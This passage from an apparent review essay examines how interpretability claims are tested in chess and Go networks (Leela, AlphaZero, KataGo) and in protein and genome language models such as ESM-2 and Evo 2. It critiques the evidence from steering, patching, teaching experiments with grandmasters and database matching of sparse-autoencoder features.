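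Any feature narrower than a rule fires only when that rule holds. High precision with low recall therefore shows that the rule is a necessary condition for the feature to fire, but features with many different meanings could share that condition. Researchers could narrow the options by taking positions where the rule holds and comparing those where the feature fires with those where it doesn't. They could then write a more specific rule and test it on new positions. If several narrow features together covered the original rule, that would support the explanation that one human concept has split into several.

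Precision also has to be compared with how often each rule holds overall, which the study doesn't report. A precision of 67% is impressive for a pattern that occurs on one square in a thousand, but not for one that occurs on half of them. The rule for the "checkmate" feature in the table is also looser than the interpretation it is meant to test, because it requires only that the queen or rook could give check on that square. Every checkmate is a check, so the precision for checkmate can't be higher than 64.5% and may be much lower.

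The three players rated the features for consistency and gave attention features an average of 3.73 out of 5, between their scores for transcoder features and individual neurons. They did not see which squares each attention feature drew on, and this may have lowered the scores. Consistency ratings don't help decide between two rules that both fit the examples.

### Why BT4 preferred another move to checkmate

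The most detailed test of these features uses the position from the first section where BT4 assigns a higher probability to a pawn capture than to mate with the queen on h7. The researchers tried to explain why BT4 gave the mate a probability of only 28.8%, although it solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

Lin and colleagues began with a bishop on d3 that supports the queen on h7. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop to h7. Blocking this connection in all three lowered the probability of mate only to 23.4%. They suggest that the network spreads the same information over many layers, so removing a few features has little effect. They then steered with *α* = −2, and the probability fell to 0.7%. But *α* = −1 already cancels a feature's contribution, so −2 replaces it with its opposite. The drop therefore shows that the network is sensitive to this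 direction, but not how much the bishop features normally contribute.

Another intervention tested a more specific prediction. One feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as though the rook defended that square too, the probability of mate fell to 9.3%. Their interpretation predicts this drop, because Black could capture the queen if the rook defended h7.

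Their explanation for BT4's hesitation involves a white pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of mate to 91.7%. Leaving it there but cancelling the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. The close agreement is good evidence that the network registers the pawn through this feature, and that the pawn causes the hesitation.

Lin and colleagues also propose that the pawn makes White's position seem secure, which biases the network towards caution. The evidence for this is much weaker. Steering against a feature that seems to indicate whether the queen is protected raised the probability of mate by 3.6 percentage points. Copying a feature for rook threats to another square lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small compared with the pawn's effect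 of more than 60 points. Most of that effect must come from some other mechanism, or from a combination of features that these tests did not include.

### Intervening without knowing the best move

Patching and steering measure changes in the network's own output, so they don't inherently require ground truth for the task. A researcher could track Leela's top-rated move instead of the winning move. She could also find Leela's predicted line by playing its top-rated move, giving it the new position and repeating. Using a weaker network to choose the altered positions doesn't require knowing the right answers either. These tests could therefore show that a superhuman network's choice of move depends on a later move, but not that either move is good.

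These interventions can still produce unnatural activations. A patched run combines the activations for one square of the altered board with those for 63 squares of the original. The steering vector that recovered the forgotten puzzles was half as long as a typical activation vector, and the researchers added it to every square. Tests with random vectors and patches to other squares show that arbitrary disruption doesn't have the same effect, but even a meaningful direction can have unnatural effects if a researcher adds too much of it. Where possible, it is better to compare the intervention with a real change to the board, as Lin and colleagues did with the g2 pawn. The inputs can also be unnatural, because the original Leela network receives the previous seven positions as well as the current one, and an altered position has no real history. Jenner and colleagues retrained the network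 to ignore the history, and Sandmann and colleagues got similar results with several ways of filling it in.

Backup pathways can hide a component's importance, because removing it may have little effect if another component can do its job. Sandmann and colleagues measured this in 2,068 forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. They cut the connection from the third move's square to the first move's square in head L12H12, and then in L13H3 as well.

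| Connections cut | Winning move loses first place |
|---|---|
| Look-ahead connection in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other connections in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Look-ahead connections in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| Strongest other connection in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

An experiment on L12H12 alone would have missed many of the cases that depend on look-ahead. In the remaining 55.6%, the network may have found the move without look-ahead, or the information may have moved by a third route. A small effect is therefore poor evidence that a component doesn't matter, although a large effect can support the claim that it does.

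The average effects in these studies are weak evidence about ordinary positions, because the puzzles are difficult, mostly forced and full of sacrifices, and Leela is known to react to the altered positions. Nobody has measured how often Leela looks ahead in a normal game. Choosing such positions doesn't bias the comparison between one square and another, however.

AlphaZero's slow queen manoeuvre is an especially poor fit for these methods. The opponent has many reasonable replies, so there is no single third move whose square a researcher could patch. The manoeuvre may also take more than seven moves to unfold, and the effects in Leela nearly disappear at seven. If patching the squares of one plausible continuation had no effect, AlphaZero's network might be representing a different continuation or using a backup pathway, or the look-ahead might happen only in the search.

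## How can a concept that no human holds be validated?

AlphaZero's queen manoeuvre comes from a study designed to find ideas that human chess lacks. Probes can't find such ideas, because someone has to supply the labels. McGrath and colleagues had also tried splitting AlphaZero's activations into recurring factors, which requires no labels, and several of the factors made sense to people. But nobody would have known whether a factor that made no sense was a new idea or noise.

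Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another. If examples of a concept help a learner with new cases, the concept contains something useful even if nobody can name it. They tested whether examples helped in this way, first with a weaker version of AlphaZero and then with four grandmasters.

### From a search to a vector

The method assumes that AlphaZero prefers one plan to another for a reason, and that this reason corresponds to a direction in its activations. It has five steps:

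1. Take positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. The stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker, so the ideas that separate them probably emerged late in training.
2. Run the search from each position. Record the line of play AlphaZero prefers and several inferior lines that branch off from it at different moves.
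3. Ignore pairs of lines with nearly equal value estimates and visit counts, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.
4. Record the network's activations at one layer for every position in the remaining lines.
5. Find the sparsest vector that scores the preferred line above the inferior ones at every step.

Write *z*⁺(*t*) for the activations at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) for those at the same step of the inferior line that branches off at step *j*. The concept vector *v* minimises

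|*v₁*| + |*v₂*| + …, subject to *v·z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v·z*⁻(*t*, *j*) for every *t* and *j*.

If the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros satisfies every constraint as printed and is as small as possible, so the working version must require some positive margin.

Suppose a network had only two activations. Subtracting the inferior line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 1) at one step and (1, −0.5) at the next, and the required margin is 1. The solution is *v* = (1, 0), which gives margins of 2 and 1. The second activation is higher for the preferred line at one step but higher for the inferior line at the other, so it can't account for the preference by itself, and giving it any weight would make the vector larger.

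In a real network, finding a vector that satisfies the constraints is weak evidence that the network represents the concept. The layer that Schut and colleagues relied on most has 16,384 activations, and a handful of lines supplies far fewer constraints. Some vector will almost always satisfy them, whether or not AlphaZero represents the concept. The evidence has to come from positions that weren't used to find the vector.

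### Checking the method on known concepts

An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes checks on concepts that people had already labelled. A researcher can take the constraints for these concepts from the labels instead of the search, then test whether the vector fits other labelled positions. Schut and colleagues report that the method found high-quality vectors from few examples.

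The study also used amplification, a form of steering that pushes the activations further along a vector. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether AlphaZero uses the concept vectors. The result is easiest to interpret for a labelled concept, because the label suggests which moves should become more likely.

These checks support the general approach, but the labelled concepts apply to single positions, whereas the new ones describe whole plans and take their constraints from the search. A method can reliably recover the labelled concepts and still produce meaningless vectors for the new ones.

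### Teaching a weaker network

For each new vector, the researchers looked for other positions, which they call prototypes, where the preferred line also outscored the inferior ones. Finding some prototypes is not evidence of a real concept, because a random vector would have them too. If a position had to satisfy ten independent inequalities to count as a prototype, about one in 1,000 positions would qualify for a random vector. In practice more would qualify, because successive positions in a game are so alike that the inequalities are not independent.

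The teachability test asks whether the prototypes have anything in common that a learner can use:

1. Divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Choose a student, which is the latest saved version of AlphaZero whose top move agrees with the final network's on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It can play chess but seems to lack the concept.
3. Train the student to match the final network's move probabilities on the training prototypes.
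4. Measure how often the two choose the same move on the test prototypes.
5. Repeat the training with random positions from AlphaZero's games and compare the results.

In Schut and colleagues' examples, students learned a concept much faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After fifty passes through a small training set, they reached a level that takes AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. Using this teaching test as a filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

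The comparison with random positions is a strength, because a weak player will learn something from any positions labelled with a stronger player's moves. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random test positions than the students trained on random positions. If they had learned only the concept from the prototypes, most of their advantage should have appeared on the concept's own test positions. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from prototypes being better training positions in general, perhaps because they are harder. Training a student on the prototypes of one concept and testing it on those of another would separate the two effects.

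The student also learns from a set of positions and moves, not from the vector, so its progress shows that the set is coherent or instructive. The vector may have been a good way to sort positions even if AlphaZero doesn't use it to choose moves.

### Is the concept new?

A teachable idea might still be one that every grandmaster knows. To look for evidence of novelty, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, then counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. Layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, had 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. Layer 23, which feeds the move probabilities, had 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers concentrated on these two layers and took the differences as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from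 human games.

The difference could also arise because the two groups reach different kinds of position. Schut and colleagues reply that the raw boards show no such gap, with 728 directions for AlphaZero and 730 for humans. That rules out a simple difference in variety, but two sets of boards can contain the same pieces on the same squares in very different combinations, and later layers respond to combinations. Games by a weaker program would be a useful comparison. If they also added directions, those directions couldn't be a sign of superhuman knowledge.

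In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones, which is compatible with the choice of late layers. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the network may equally have already used the information and discarded it.

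To filter individual concepts, Schut and colleagues calculate a novelty score. They find the main directions of variation for each set of games, try to rebuild the concept vector from *k* of them, and subtract the error for AlphaZero's directions from the error for the human ones:

novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ *βᵢuᵢ*(human)‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ *γᵢuᵢ*(AlphaZero)‖².

The *u*'s are the directions, and the *β*'s and *γ*'s are whatever weights give the smallest errors. (The published formula takes the *u*'s from the wrong half of the matrix decomposition, the one that describes positions instead of activations, which is presumably a slip in notation.)

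For example, let *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose human games vary only along (1, 0) and AlphaZero's only along (0, 1). The best reconstruction from the human direction is (0.6, 0), which leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. The best from AlphaZero's direction is (0, 0.8), with an error of 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

A concept passes if its score is positive for every *k* tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that survived the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates, down from 24. The threshold is low, so a vector of (0.70, 0.714) in the example would pass with a score of only 0.02, even though it fits the two sets of games almost equally well.

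The larger difficulty is that the score measures positions rather than what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but seldom get the chance to play it, or may know it from analysis that never appears in a game record. The vectors also come from AlphaZero's games, which probably gives AlphaZero's directions an advantage in reconstructing them. Scoring familiar concepts, with vectors found in the same way from the same games, would show how large this advantage is. If a bishop sacrifice that every club player knows also scored as novel, the filter would be of little use.

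### Teaching four grandmasters

The grandmasters were among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. They solved a set of puzzles without help.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

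Nobody told the participants what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. They wrote down their reasoning, and according to the 2023 version of the paper, a right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
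| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published gain for the fourth grandmaster is 6 points, which fits 7 of 16 puzzles solved rather than 7 of 15. All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from solving 25% of the puzzles to 47%. If every puzzle were an independent trial, a difference this large would arise by chance only 2% or 3% of the time. But the puzzles are clustered by player, with at least 12 per player in each phase, and one player accounts for 5 of the 11 extra solutions.

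Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error can't be right. With 8 gains, 2 losses and a net gain of 11 solved puzzles, the smallest possible standard error is about 0.3, which puts the average less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than reported.

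### What else could explain the improvement?

The study used AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers, so it measured whether grandmasters chose those moves more often. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises it as showing that grandmasters can improve their own play by watching AlphaZero's. Choosing AlphaZero's moves more often usually means playing better, because AlphaZero is the stronger player, but strong engines can be badly wrong in unusual positions, and the grandmasters doubted some of its moves. The researchers removed positions covered by endgame tablebases, where the answers would have been easiest to verify. They could have used an unrelated engine to measure how much worse the grandmasters' own choices were than AlphaZero's.

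The two phases used different puzzles. These were allocated at random, so neither set should be harder on average, but four puzzles are too few for differences in difficulty to cancel out. If the grandmasters had learned nothing and solved 36% of the puzzles in both phases, luck alone would have produced a gain on four or five of the 13 concepts and a loss on about as many. The actual result was 8 gains and 2 losses, which is better, but not overwhelmingly so. The players also solved the puzzles at home, so their time and concentration could have varied between phases.

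No grandmaster studied a different set of puzzles for comparison. This is the most serious gap, because the experiment with networks had such a control and showed that networks also learn something from random AlphaZero positions. An experiment by Warren and others, described in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), shows how much a control can change the interpretation of a result. People studied cases involving blood alcohol content with one of three types of explanation, then made predictions about new cases. Those given the most effective type, which described how a different input would change the result, were 63.6% accurate. A control group scored 59.0%, so the explanations themselves added less than five percentage points.

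Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the grandmasters to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They argue that elite players already search for hidden ideas and are harder to prime than weaker players. This is reasonable, but a player who fails all 12 puzzles and then sees 12 quiet, strange solutions also learns what kind of solution the test rewards. Every puzzle in the final phase also had an AlphaZero-style solution, so players were never penalized for expecting one.

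The comparison with ordinary study matters most for judging the interpretability method. In the second phase, the grandmasters saw only positions and moves, which anyone can get from an engine without looking at its activations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and others which found that after DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo appeared, human players improved by abandoning traditional strategies. They had no concept vectors to help them. In the chess study, the vectors determined which puzzles were grouped together. To test whether this grouping helped, the researchers would have had to teach some players with equally difficult AlphaZero puzzles chosen without the vectors. This control would serve the same purpose as the black-box baseline in Pando.

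Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that only a larger study could support statistical conclusions. They also mention variation in puzzle difficulty and players overthinking. They limited the search to sparse, linear vectors and assumed a single concept explains each plan, so they may have missed many concepts or merged several into one.

### What do the puzzles have in common?

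On puzzles for one concept, a grandmaster's score rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop reaches the same square either way, but the pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. In one continuation, White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stands better, but the same trade would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

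In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves the queen to d2 and prepares to sacrifice a pawn on b4, in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this plan too and called the idea useful but "not natural".

These accounts of individual moves are good explanations in that anyone with a strong engine can test them by moving the h6 pawn back and seeing whether the evaluation changes. But they explain the game, and neither shows that the two plans share a single idea. Schut and colleagues admit that the connection may not be obvious. They describe the concept as involving the use of tactical threats to improve the placement of pieces and restrict the opponent, which would cover a good deal of master chess.

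They also tried to locate the concept by fitting a graph of its relations to familiar ones. The concept had a positive link to space (control of territory), which they explain by noting that the plans gain space. A link from space back to the concept was negative, which they attribute to space being easier to gain when you have little. Both explanations are plausible, but if the interpretation can fit either a positive or a negative link, neither link tests it.

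*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing more directly whether someone has learned a machine's concept by asking them to predict where it applies. For AlphaZero, a researcher could show a grandmaster two continuations and ask which one the concept vector scores higher. The vector's scores determine the correct answer, so nobody needs to know the best move. If trained grandmasters could do this well, they would have learned what the vector measures, which the puzzle scores don't show. However, they could do well even if AlphaZero didn't use the vector to choose its moves.

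### Asking professionals to interpret patterns in Go

In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) also hoped to teach people something new, but they relied on experts' interpretations instead of a test. They studied the part of KataGo that estimates White's chance of winning. For each position, they selected ten stones, five of each colour, and recorded this estimate in log-odds, *v*, for all 1,024 boards that result from keeping or removing each of the ten.

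From these values they calculated how much each group of stones contributes as a group. For stones 1 and 2, the effect is

*I*(1, 2) = *v*(1, 2) − *v*(1) − *v*(2) + *v*(neither).

If *v* is 0 with neither stone, 0.2 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 1.0 with both, the pair contributes 0.5 beyond what the stones contribute separately. This is an AND pattern, because the effect disappears if either stone is removed. Zhou and colleagues added OR patterns, which take effect if any stone in the group is present, and chose the combination of patterns with the smallest total effect. They also corrected for boards with many more stones of one colour and penalised patterns of six or more stones, which rarely recur in other games.

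About 100 to 250 patterns were enough to explain a position. That is too many to teach, so the researchers, guided by professional players, picked out 50 smaller groups of stones that appeared within many patterns. Each group gets a share of the effect of every pattern that contains it. For example, a group of three stones in a five-stone pattern gets three-fifths of that pattern's effect.

The patterns closely reproduced KataGo's estimates on all 1,024 boards. This is weak validation, because any 1,024 numbers can be written exactly as a sum of 1,024 AND effects, even the outputs of a network that has learned nothing. It is more informative that over 90% of the patterns had little effect, though this depends partly on a procedure that searches for few and small patterns. A comparison with an untrained network would show how much. Removing stones also creates boards that rarely occur in a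 game, and KataGo's estimates for them may mean little.

The professionals recognised many of the results. In one game, adding a particular white stone to either of two groups lowered the group's score, and the players agreed that the resulting combination of white stones had little effect. In another game, they could not explain why one group of three stones favoured White with a score of 1.00 while another that shared two of those stones favoured Black with a score of 1.15. Zhou and colleagues present such conflicts as new insights into Go.

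The unfamiliar cases might be concepts that no human holds, but KataGo could be misjudging the position, or the calculation could have produced a pattern that KataGo doesn't use. The study can't distinguish these possibilities. The professionals also co-wrote the study and helped choose the groups, so their agreement on the familiar cases is weaker evidence than agreement from independent players who didn't know the scores. Despite its gaps, the grandmaster study is a stronger test, because its new puzzles could have shown that the players had learned nothing.

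### Near misses

A concept should also fail to apply where it doesn't belong, which the grandmaster study didn't test. Press and Golubev built such a test for explanations in words in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026). They took 100 positions from master games, each with a best move that keeps a modest advantage and a weaker move that loses it, and had the engine Stockfish play on after each move. They then gave a language model four positions from each continuation and had it write a short program, called a motif, that should return "true" only for positions that follow the best move.

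They then run the program on 24 new positions: eight good, eight bad and eight near misses. The near misses follow the good line until the stronger side makes a mistake. The score is the lowest of the accuracies on the three groups. In one case, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good positions from the bad ones but was also present in a near miss, so it had little to do with why the move was good.

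When Press and Golubev asked eight language models for motifs, the average scores ranged from 3.1% to 17.3%. Letting the models build a library of motifs first, and keeping only those more common in winning positions than in losing ones, raised the range to 17.4–29.6%. These scores are still lower than the average of about 35% that a program would get by tossing a coin for each position. An irrelevant motif often gives the same answer on every board and scores zero.

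Fifteen titled players who had not seen the scores then compared pairs of explanations and preferred the higher-scoring one 60.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 49.8% to 71.5%). When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time, so expert preference can be unreliable even for ordinary positions and familiar ideas.

The motifs are mostly familiar ideas, including extra material and the advantage of two bishops, and Press and Golubev say that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's reasoning. But a teaching experiment could easily include near misses among its final puzzles, which would look like the concept's prototypes but have an ordinary best move. Grandmasters who had learned the concept would play the ordinary move, unlike those who had only learned to expect something strange.

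### Repeating the experiment

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the grandmaster study or a detailed reply to it. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual answers to protect their privacy. But they released all the puzzles, so another team could give them to other strong players alongside a control set.

A larger pool of grandmasters may not be necessary if each player solves puzzles for four concepts, studies only two of them, and then takes a test on all four. Gains on the unstudied concepts would measure practice and priming, and any extra gain on the studied ones would measure what the lesson taught. Varying which two concepts each player studies would control for differences in difficulty.

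Weaker players are easier to recruit. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) recruited 20 through local chess clubs for an experiment on engine advice that took each player about an hour. But Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they expected only players at the limit of human knowledge to be able to learn such concepts from examples alone. A failure to teach club players would therefore reveal little about the concepts.

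Another option is to teach the concept to a program that imitates human play. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (2026) proposes adding machine-learned tactics to Maia, an engine trained to play like people of a given strength, and measuring whether it wins more games against the unmodified version. Researchers could repeat the lesson thousands of times with every control, and winning games is a better measure of useful knowledge than agreeing with a teacher. However, the tactics in that study resembled a beginner's, and the moves they suggested were less like Stockfish's than random moves were. The test also requires an engine like Maia to learn from examples as a person does, and nobody has shown that it can.

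The concepts could come from Leela, which is open to anyone. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) has already applied a similar contrast to Leela, using sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguish good lines from bad ones. Researchers could also remove a concept's direction from Leela's activations and check whether the engine stops finding the plans that the concept is supposed to explain, a test that the teaching experiments leave out.

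## How are features in protein and genome models checked?

A grandmaster who doesn't recognise a concept can still play through the moves, but biologists have no equivalent for protein and genome models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which databases record as a string of letters, one for each kind of amino acid. Insulin, for example, begins MALWMRLLPLLA. ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models, learns from such strings by predicting the amino acids hidden during training, about 15% of the total, from the rest (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026, *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*). Genome language models learn from DNA, which has an alphabet of four letters. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained one to predict the next letter, using 9.3 trillion letters from every domain of life (*Genome modeling and design across all domains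 of life with Evo 2*). Neither model needs labels, but to predict well it has to pick up regularities that come from how proteins fold and what genes do. Nobody can see these regularities in the letters, so an expert who reads twenty sequences that activate the same feature usually can't tell what they have in common.

### Matching features to databases

Biologists have spent decades recording what stretches of sequence do. Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts curate by hand, labels binding sites and domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit), among other things. The standard check on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is to look for features that activate on the stretches the database labels. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied this check to ESM-2 and found up to 2,548 features per layer that correlated strongly with known concepts, covering up to 143 of them.

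Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the check to a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters, whose activations the program ESMFold uses to predict a protein's three-dimensional structure. They counted a concept as found if at least one feature matched it with an F1 above 0.5. The table compares the 3-billion-parameter model with a much smaller one, using SAEs of the same design and size.

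| Kind of concept | Concepts tested | Found, 3 billion parameters | Found, 8 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 193 | 50 |
| Regions | 55 | 19 | 10 |
| Motifs (short functional patterns) | 37 | 6 | 2 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| All, including other kinds | 476 | 233 | 72 |

The larger model apparently represents more of what biologists know, although even its SAE found few of the motifs.

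These F1 scores are calculated more leniently than the ones in the chess tests. Precision counts amino acids, but recall counts domains, so a whole domain counts as found if the feature fires anywhere inside it. Suppose ten proteins each have a domain of 100 amino acids, and a feature fires on three amino acids in eight of these domains and nowhere else. Its precision is 1. If recall counted amino acids, it would be 24/1,000 and the F1 would be 0.05. Because recall counts domains, it is 8/10 and the F1 is 0.89. The adjustment is reasonable, because a feature may mark just the part of a domain that carries out its function, but a match doesn't show which part the feature detects or why.

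As with SAEs on language models, some matches between features and concepts may be due to chance, especially when a concept has few recorded examples. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (Hou, Liu and Shen, 2025) therefore left out motifs whose verified examples covered fewer than 20 amino acids. It compared 40,960 features with 270 experimentally verified motifs, and the best feature for each motif had a median AUROC of 0.88. The SAE was trained with a penalty that encourages nearby amino acids to activate similar features. Without the penalty, the median was 0.80.

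A feature can score well on a motif without representing it. One feature matched 17 different motifs with an AUROC above 0.9. All 17 sit at the same end of the protein chain, and the feature couldn't detect motifs found elsewhere. Someone who had compared it with only one of the 17 would probably have named it after that motif. Its firing depends on more than position, since it fired on 96% of the proteins with a known motif at that end but only 39% of a random sample.

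### When a feature and a database disagree

Suppose a feature fires on 100 regions, and a database lists 60 of them as binding sites. Its measured precision is 0.60. Its true precision is 0.90 if 30 of the other 40 regions are unrecorded binding sites, but 0.60 if none are. Comparing the feature with the database can't distinguish these cases. This problem doesn't arise with the location of chess pieces, because a program can label every square.

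Checking a sample of the unlisted regions by another method would help estimate how many are real. If 15 out of 20 were real, a reasonable estimate for all 40 would be 30, which gives a precision of 0.90. Database gaps are largest for organisms that few people study, so a feature's measured precision will be most misleading there. Those are also the organisms for which new discoveries would be most useful.

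When one database lacks a label, another can sometimes supply it. *InterPLM* shows that features can fill in annotations missing from protein databases. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) gives a procedure for deciding which features are reliable enough for this. Its steps include matching each feature to more than 20 sources of annotation and comparing the local structures of the proteins where the feature is active.

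In one confirmed case, a surprising feature was correct and revealed an error in the records. *Decode-gLM* describes SAEs trained on the Nucleotide Transformer, a genome model whose training data was supposed to exclude viral genomes. The SAEs still had features for viral regulatory elements, including the CMV enhancer, a stretch of viral DNA that boosts gene activity. The researchers traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases.

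A larger review shows how often such suspicions fail. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and a prophage is a phage whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, scanned 80 bacterial genomes with classifiers built on genome models. They found 305 regions that at least two models flagged as prophages but their reference list did not include. They then examined the genes in each region by hand:

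| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely phage | 22 |
| Possible phage | 92 |
| Weak phage signal | 113 |
| Other mobile DNA (genomic islands and similar elements) | 47 |
| Unlikely phage | 31 |

One of the likely phages, in the bacterium *Gordonia iterans*, was about 44,000 letters long and contained eight genes for the phage's head, ten for its tail and three for breaking open the host cell. The reference list was therefore incomplete, and the models' measured scores were somewhat too low. But only 7% of the unlisted regions were likely phages, or 37% including the possible ones, so unlisted regions can't be assumed to be discoveries. Agreement between models didn't reliably identify phages either. Among the regions that at least ten models flagged, nine were likely phages and ten had only a weak signal.

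These candidates came from trained classifiers rather than SAE features. People judged each candidate by the genes they recognised in its region, so a phage made of unfamiliar genes would have received a low grade.

### Evo 2's prophage feature

Brixi and colleagues found SAE features in Evo 2 using contrastive feature search, which looks for features that are more active in stretches of DNA containing a known element than elsewhere. They found features for genes, the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene, and structural elements of the encoded proteins. They used some of the human gene features to map genes in the woolly mammoth, which was not in the training data. This is a useful check on new data, but a fairly easy one, because mammoth genes closely resemble those of living mammals. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* tested Evo 2 on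 55 human genomic concepts. SAE features were more interpretable than the model's raw activations on 42 of them, and reached an F1 above 0.7 on 26.

Feature f/19746 in the genome model Evo 2 fires on prophages in the *E. coli* genome. It also fires on CRISPR spacers, which are fragments of phage DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. When Brixi and colleagues scrambled the letters of the spacers, the feature still fired. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and has not simply memorised phage sequences. The test also shows that "prophage" is too narrow a description of the feature, because it can fire on DNA that comes from no phage if that DNA sits where a spacer belongs.

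The feature also fired on regions that geNomad, a conventional detection program, did not label as phage. These regions contained genes associated with prophages, such as integrases, which insert DNA into a genome. But other kinds of mobile DNA also carry integrases, and Lindsey and colleagues found that such elements are easy to confuse with prophages. The integrases make it plausible that these regions are prophages but do not confirm it.

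Since the search had picked f/19746 because it fired on prophages, the feature needed a test on other genomes. Lindsey and colleagues ran it on their 80 genomes, which contain 386 verified prophages. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alarms, and TN and FN are the numbers of windows of DNA that the detector correctly and wrongly leaves unflagged. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one about 0. Suppose 50 of a genome's 1,000 windows lie in prophages, and a detector flags 60 windows, 40 of them correctly. Its MCC is (40 × 930 − 20 × 10) / √(60 × 50 × 950 × 940) = 0.71. A detector that flagged nothing would be right about 95% of the windows, but by convention its MCC would be 0.

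The feature's average MCC was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. A single feature that the SAE learned without prophage labels therefore performed nearly as well as a classifier trained to detect prophages. GeNomad scored 0.11 higher than the classifier.

The feature's performance varied a lot between genomes. In some it fired cleanly on the prophages, while in others it produced a noisy background signal or fired in a few places unrelated to prophages. The scores also depend on a program that smooths the signal, merges nearby peaks and discards weak or short ones, so 0.636 measures the feature and this program together. Someone annotating a newly sequenced bacterium would need to know whether the feature works in that genome, which can't be determined from the average.

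### Ruling out sequence composition

GC content, the share of G and C among the letters of DNA, varies along a genome and between species, and it can make a feature appear to represent something it doesn't. SP1, for example, is a transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off by binding to short patterns in DNA. It binds to sequences containing GGGCGG. In random DNA with 40% GC content, this pattern would begin at about 0.006% of positions. At 60%, it would begin at about 0.07%, 11 times as often. A feature that responded only to GC-rich DNA would therefore fire near many SP1 patterns, and a database comparison could wrongly label it an SP1 feature.

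*Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features* (Ali, 2026) compared features in two genome models with known binding patterns in the usual way and found hundreds of spurious matches, caused by GC content and repetitive DNA. Ali then compared sequences with matched composition and removed individual features while each model was running to see whether its predictions changed. For each of three transcription factors in each model, 7 to 14 of the 15 features tested passed. Random features and scrambled binding labels gave no detectable signal.

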